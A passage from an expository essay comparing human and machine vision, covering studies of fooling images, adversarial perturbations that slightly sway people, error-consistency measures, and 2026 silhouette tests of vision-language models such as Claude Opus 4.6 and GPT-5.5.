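Only GPT-6.1 Terra counted the wolf's fifth leg, in all three attempts. The other three models answered "four" every time. All four models said the bird had two legs. Zhang and colleagues had picked pictures that their edited model got right and other versions of Qwen mostly missed, so the table shows that the error persists but not how common it is.

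In October 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on Vo and colleagues' benchmark with a higher score of 83.6%, according to the comparison site AnotherWrapper (2026). The site collects scores from public tests, which may have been run under different conditions from either study. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Alzahrani and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models would notice the wolf's extra leg.

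## Do people see what the machine sees?

People can plainly see the extra leg in a picture of a five-legged wolf, but what they see in the fooling images is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgement in calling those images unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the evolved patterns to about 200 people online. They told participants that a machine had labelled an object in each picture, sometimes with surprising results, and asked them to guess the label.

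Each picture came with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 pictures.

People could choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" just by seeing a golden blob, so Zhou and Firestone made the choice harder. In one experiment, the wrong label was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel picture. In another, people saw all 48 labels at once. A third group wasn't told about a machine and answered the question "What is this?" from the same 48 labels. Other groups saw static, altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, or computer-generated objects with misleading surfaces, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill. In each of the eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants matched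 the network more often than chance.

### How strong the agreement was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They objected that counting the people who beat chance shows that some agreement exists but not how much. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone had counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people guessing at random would also be counted as agreeing with it.

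The table shows average agreement instead.

| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to match with a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
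| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance in every row, but usually not by much. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels picked the same label as the network for even half the pictures.

People's agreement with the machine also varied widely between pictures. A pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and many people said so. The "computer keyboard" has rows of rectangles, which could be a keyboard or several other things. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no higher than guessing would produce.

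### Better wrong answers

If people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels, they should do worse when the other labels fit equally well. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns. One pattern, which a network had labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which can all include such a curve. Across the ten patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They chose it 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were drawn at random from the original 48 labels.

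The researchers had picked the competing labels by eye to suit the pictures, so some drop was inevitable. But the network had those same labels available, along with the rest of the ImageNet list, and its confidence in its answer was still above 99%. People couldn't find what made "volcano" a so much better label than "table lamp" for the network.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the search had selected the pictures for their effect on one network. Even a second copy of AlexNet rarely matched the first one's near-certainty. In a later experiment, Dujmović and colleagues therefore used 20 pictures that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. People again chose the networks' label much more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. They agreed with one another more than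 with the networks, so they weren't answering at random.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that if the altered part of a picture is visible, and the picture reliably fools various accurate systems, people will tend to judge that it resembles the label. The 20 pictures support a weak version of this conjecture, in which the picture resembles the label more than it resembles a random object. They count against a stronger version, in which the label is the best description available.

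The choice of picture mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had published five patterns per category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. Other participants then tried to label the chosen patterns. They did much better than chance on the most lifelike patterns and worse than chance on the least lifelike, although the network was equally confident about both. The network's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether people will see a resemblance, although choosing the most and least lifelike patterns guaranteed some gap in people's results.

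The two groups also got different results with static. Zhou and Firestone used eight of the published examples, and people matched each one with its label more often than chance. Looking closely at those pictures sometimes reveals a faint object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues made new static that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and asked people which of three pictures contained the named object. People did no better than chance, overall or on any single picture.

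Zhou and Firestone didn't think their participants had really recognised the objects. They suggested that the fooling images look like bagels and pinwheels in the way that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. If a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, its output can't show this difference between looking like an object and being one.

### Small changes that sway people slightly

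People who look at the altered bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich see a bus and have no reason to consider anything else. To test whether such alterations have a weaker influence on people, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

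The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also gave each network a first step that blurred the picture away from the centre, as the human eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, so they were visible, but people with unlimited time could generally still tell what the photograph showed.

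For comparison, participants also saw photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation adds the same amount of noise but no longer matches the photograph, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

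A second test by Elsayed and colleagues makes it less likely that people made the extra mistakes only because the perturbation covered useful parts of the animal. They showed people pictures for which neither answer was correct, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and asked whether each picture showed a cat or a dog. People chose the label that the perturbation favoured more than half the time.

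Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps. They took one photograph, perturbed one copy towards "cat" and another towards "truck", and showed the two side by side. Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. On other trials, they had to say which copy in such a pair looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the less distorted copy would pick the same one for both questions and score 50% overall.

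With changes of only two steps, people picked the predicted copy 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of perturbation, people were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. The effect is far too small to notice in a single answer, but it was statistically clear with nearly 400 participants. People still made few mistakes when they had to name a single picture, even with changes of 16 steps.

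When participants compared the two directly, perturbations made with a vision transformer swayed them more than those made with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks both respond to subtle regularities in natural images. Because the two kinds of network process pictures quite differently, a particular resemblance between convolutional networks and the brain is unlikely to explain this shared response.

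### Measuring shared mistakes

The experiments so far compare people and machines on pictures made to fool machines. A broader comparison tests whether the same pictures are difficult for both. Accuracy can't show this, because two observers can each be right 80% of the time and fail on completely different pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa for this purpose and called the result error consistency. It begins with the share of pictures on which two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

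$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take two observers who are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68% by chance. Suppose that they actually agree on 76%. Then

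$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

In this case they both fail on 8 of the same pictures instead of 4. The value would be 1 if they failed on the same 20 pictures, and −0.25 if they never failed on the same picture.

The measure doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls it a clock, they count as agreeing because both were wrong. Unequal accuracies also limit the maximum value. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% in the 2020 study and networks 54%. Even if a network with that accuracy had been right only on pictures that people also got right, the value could not have exceeded about 0.56.

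Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. Error consistency with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.080 for AlexNet, and only 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its designers considered the best available model of object recognition in the primate brain. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored 0.711 with each other, so their errors were far more alike than those of two people were on average.

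The networks also resembled one another on line drawings and silhouettes. Networks with better ImageNet accuracy were closer to people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people and these networks probably use very different strategies.

Two observers that share a strategy will also share errors, but a high value would not have shown that they share a strategy. They can make the same mistakes for different reasons, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list using different procedures.

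### Silhouettes in 2026

Some current models misidentify the same silhouettes that people do. In August 2026, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from the 2018 texture study, five for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. It compared the models' answers with those ten people gave in 2018.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5) matched the average error consistency between two people. The table shows two of these four and some of the other models.

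| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |

People saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, but the models had no such limit, so "more accurate than people" here means more accurate than people at a glance. Correctly naming a shape that most people missed in that time also lowers a model's error consistency with people, so a low value doesn't necessarily indicate worse vision.

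With only 80 pictures, the ranking of the models is uncertain, and a typical accuracy figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points either way. Still, newer models were clearly not always closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.329, while its predecessor scored 0.589.

ResNet-50's accuracy also depends on how the researchers obtained its answers. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' ordinary ImageNet labels into the 16 categories. Athreya and Malladi instead used another 80 silhouettes to calculate ResNet-50's typical internal response to each category, then assigned each test silhouette to the category with the closest response. ResNet-50's answers therefore relied on example silhouettes, while the chat models had only the 16 category names.

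*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, April 2026), another silhouette study, reached a much bleaker conclusion. It tested 26 vision-language models on silhouettes from six collections, including one of Pokémon characters. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 open models on the original pictures and on the silhouettes.

| Collection | Possible names | Original pictures | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
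| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| ImageNet objects | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| Objects with intricate outlines | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| Thin objects | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| Bird species | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Pokémon | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The studies tested some of the same models, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different results. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly named 82.3% of Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, but only 54.7% of the ones with intricate outlines and 1.3% of the Pokémon.

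Much of the difference probably comes from what each study asked the model to do. Athreya and Malladi listed 16 broad categories and asked the model to pick one. Baranwal and colleagues required the exact name, gave no credit for synonyms, and used many very specific names. A model that answered "dog" for a beagle would be right in the first study and wrong in the second. A silhouette may not contain enough information to tell a beagle from another hound.

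The exact-naming rule can't explain everything, because it also applied to the original pictures, and accuracy still fell by 19 points on the 20 everyday categories. These objects were often in awkward poses or partly hidden, whereas the 2018 silhouettes came from clear photographs on white backgrounds. Baranwal and colleagues also shrank every silhouette to at most 200 pixels on its longer side, which they say may have caused some errors. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. A simple first test would be to give a model the same silhouettes with and without a list of names.

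Baranwal and colleagues say the models fail because their design leaves them unable to recognise objects by shape alone. Their own figures don't fully support this. Accuracy on thin objects fell by only about one point, and Claude Haiku 4.5 named 27.6% of the Pokémon in colour and 27.4% in silhouette. The researchers also had little human data to compare the models with. They estimate that dedicated fans can name about 70% of the first generation of Pokémon from silhouettes but very few of the later ones, and they don't describe testing people on the other five collections. The results measure how much accuracy the models lose without colour and surface detail, but they don't establish whether people would lose less.

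### Whether the failures are defects

If a program is meant to name objects for people, an engineer can reasonably call any wrong name a defect, whatever caused it. Labelling a bus an ostrich is clearly a defect by that standard. The fooling images are harder to judge, because no label on the list is correct and people who had to choose a label also picked one.

The network's confidence is easier to criticise than its choice of label. Zhou and Firestone suggested that a crowd might look very confident too if each person's answer counted as a vote and softmax turned the votes into percentages. But when people chose from 48 labels, their votes for most of the patterns were spread over many labels, with no clear favourite. If each label's share of the votes were read as confidence, the crowd would have been unsure about most of the pictures that the network labelled with more than 99% confidence.

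People who regard the failures as defects often expect better training to remove them. The silhouette results partly support this view, since most recent models can name broad categories from an outline. They also show that making fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily make a model more like people. SigLIP and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer mistakes than Claude Opus 4.6, but their mistakes were less like people's.

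### Patterns that people hardly use

The relabelling experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that some of the failures come from real patterns in photographs. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that this reveals "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepted that networks may detect predictive features that people can't interpret. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), he argued that judging such features requires an account of artefacts, which are things that the process of observation introduces. Lens flare, for example, can be mistaken for an object in the scene, but someone who knows how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was.

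Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations towards "cat" have a small but consistent effect on people, making an omelette, for example, look more like a cat. This suggests that at least some of the perturbations' content is related to cats, since pure artefacts of how networks process pictures would not obviously have this effect. People seem to use these patterns a little, though networks give them far more weight, so the phrase "patterns people do not use" is slightly too strong.

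This evidence applies best to perturbations computed against several networks at once, which should favour patterns the networks share. Dujmović and colleagues made their new static by targeting one network at a time, and people found nothing in it. It might contain a real pattern that people can't detect, or it might work because of a peculiarity of the target network.

If other ImageNet networks gave such static the same label, that would be some evidence of a real pattern, but these networks make very similar mistakes and could just as easily share an artefact. Testing systems trained in other ways would provide stronger evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with non-robust features and found them much less useful to systems trained without labels, which suggests that at least some of what networks learn depends on the kind of training.

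### Unequal conditions

Psychologists distinguish between performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, what they know or can do. For example, a person who can't read a sign in the dark may still be able to read. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to machines. If people and machines work under different constraints, their answers may differ without a deep difference in what they can do.

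People seem unaffected by tiny perturbations when they name a picture, but they show some sensitivity to them when they compare two copies side by side. Machines can also hold information that their answers don't show. The small LLaVA model that nearly always answered that mammals had four legs still carried most of the information about the fifth leg in its last layer.

Comparisons between people and machines can also be unfair when they expect too much of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The ten people in the 2018 silhouette test got more than a quarter of the pictures wrong, and some pairs agreed only slightly more than chance on which pictures they got wrong, with an error consistency as low as 0.15. A machine that disagrees with one person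 may therefore be no more unusual than a second person would be.

If unequal conditions explain the gap between people and machines, making the conditions more equal should shrink it. Zhou and Firestone thought that people may miss the faintest perturbations because of the limits of their eyes, not because they recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many of the machines' failures involve things people can see clearly, such as an object in an odd pose. When people had to choose between closely matched labels for the evolved patterns, as AlexNet also did, they agreed with it less.

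Machines don't always do better with more time. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested models on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, at its highest level of reasoning effort, scored 10.6%, although it is one of the four models whose mistakes on silhouettes resemble people's. When models could write and run their own image-processing programs, they scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. These tools narrowed the gap, but a large part of it remained.

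### Networks as models of human vision

Some psychologists and neuroscientists use image-recognition networks as models of how the brain recognises objects, partly because activity inside the networks helps to predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Dujmović and colleagues consider the fooling images a serious problem for this approach. They think a good model should rely on the features people rely on, especially shape and the relations between parts, and ignore the features people ignore.

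In the 2020 results on error consistency for ImageNet networks, CORnet-S made almost the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes had little in common with people's. CORnet-S was designed to resemble the brain and scored well on a set of brain comparisons. A network can evidently predict some brain activity and still behave quite unlike a person.

Claude Opus 4.6's result on silhouettes shows that this doesn't hold for every machine and every task. But human-like performance on one visual task is weak evidence of human-like performance on another. The same model did poorly on another of Athreya and Malladi's tests, in which it had to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects. It agreed with people's usual choice 40.4% of the time, while always choosing the same position would have scored 39%. When people repeat that test, they agree with the usual choice about 86% of the time.

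A match in behaviour also wouldn't explain how people see. The companies that make the four best-matching models don't publish their weights, so outside researchers can't examine how those models process a silhouette. A psychologist studying why people mistake one outline for another would learn little from a model that makes the same mistake for unknown reasons.

### What a different kind of perception would mean

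Some people attribute machines' failures to a different kind of perception rather than to defects. This claim would mean very little if it referred only to machines occasionally disagreeing with people, since people disagree with one another too. To be testable, it has to predict something beyond the errors already observed.

If machines share a way of seeing that differs from ours, separately built machines should fail on the same pictures as each other but on different pictures from people, even when everyone has the same time, detail and choice of answers. The 16 networks from 2020 came close to this pattern on cue-conflict images. However, they had all learned from ImageNet, so their shared mistakes could reflect its photographs and labels rather than anything general about machines. The 2026 silhouette results favour that explanation. Error consistency with people ranged from 0.172 to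 0.589 across models with different training, which would be surprising if all machines saw shapes in the same way.

Another prediction is that the machine's way of seeing follows rules that people could learn and apply to new pictures. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, people's matches improved over the eight trials, which is a hint of such learning. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out the ones they had already used. A better test would train people on one set of fooling images and then ask them to predict a network's labels for another. If they improved, the labels would follow a rule that people can learn but don't normally use. A failure to improve wouldn't show that there is no rule, because people might be unable to pick it up from examples.

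Testing both predictions also requires letting people and machines answer equally freely. None of these experiments showed people and current models the same fooling images and let both say that there was no object. If both called the school bus picture "yellow and black stripes", much of the original disagreement would have come from the fixed list of labels. If the models still answered "school bus" while people didn't, the list could not explain that disagreement.
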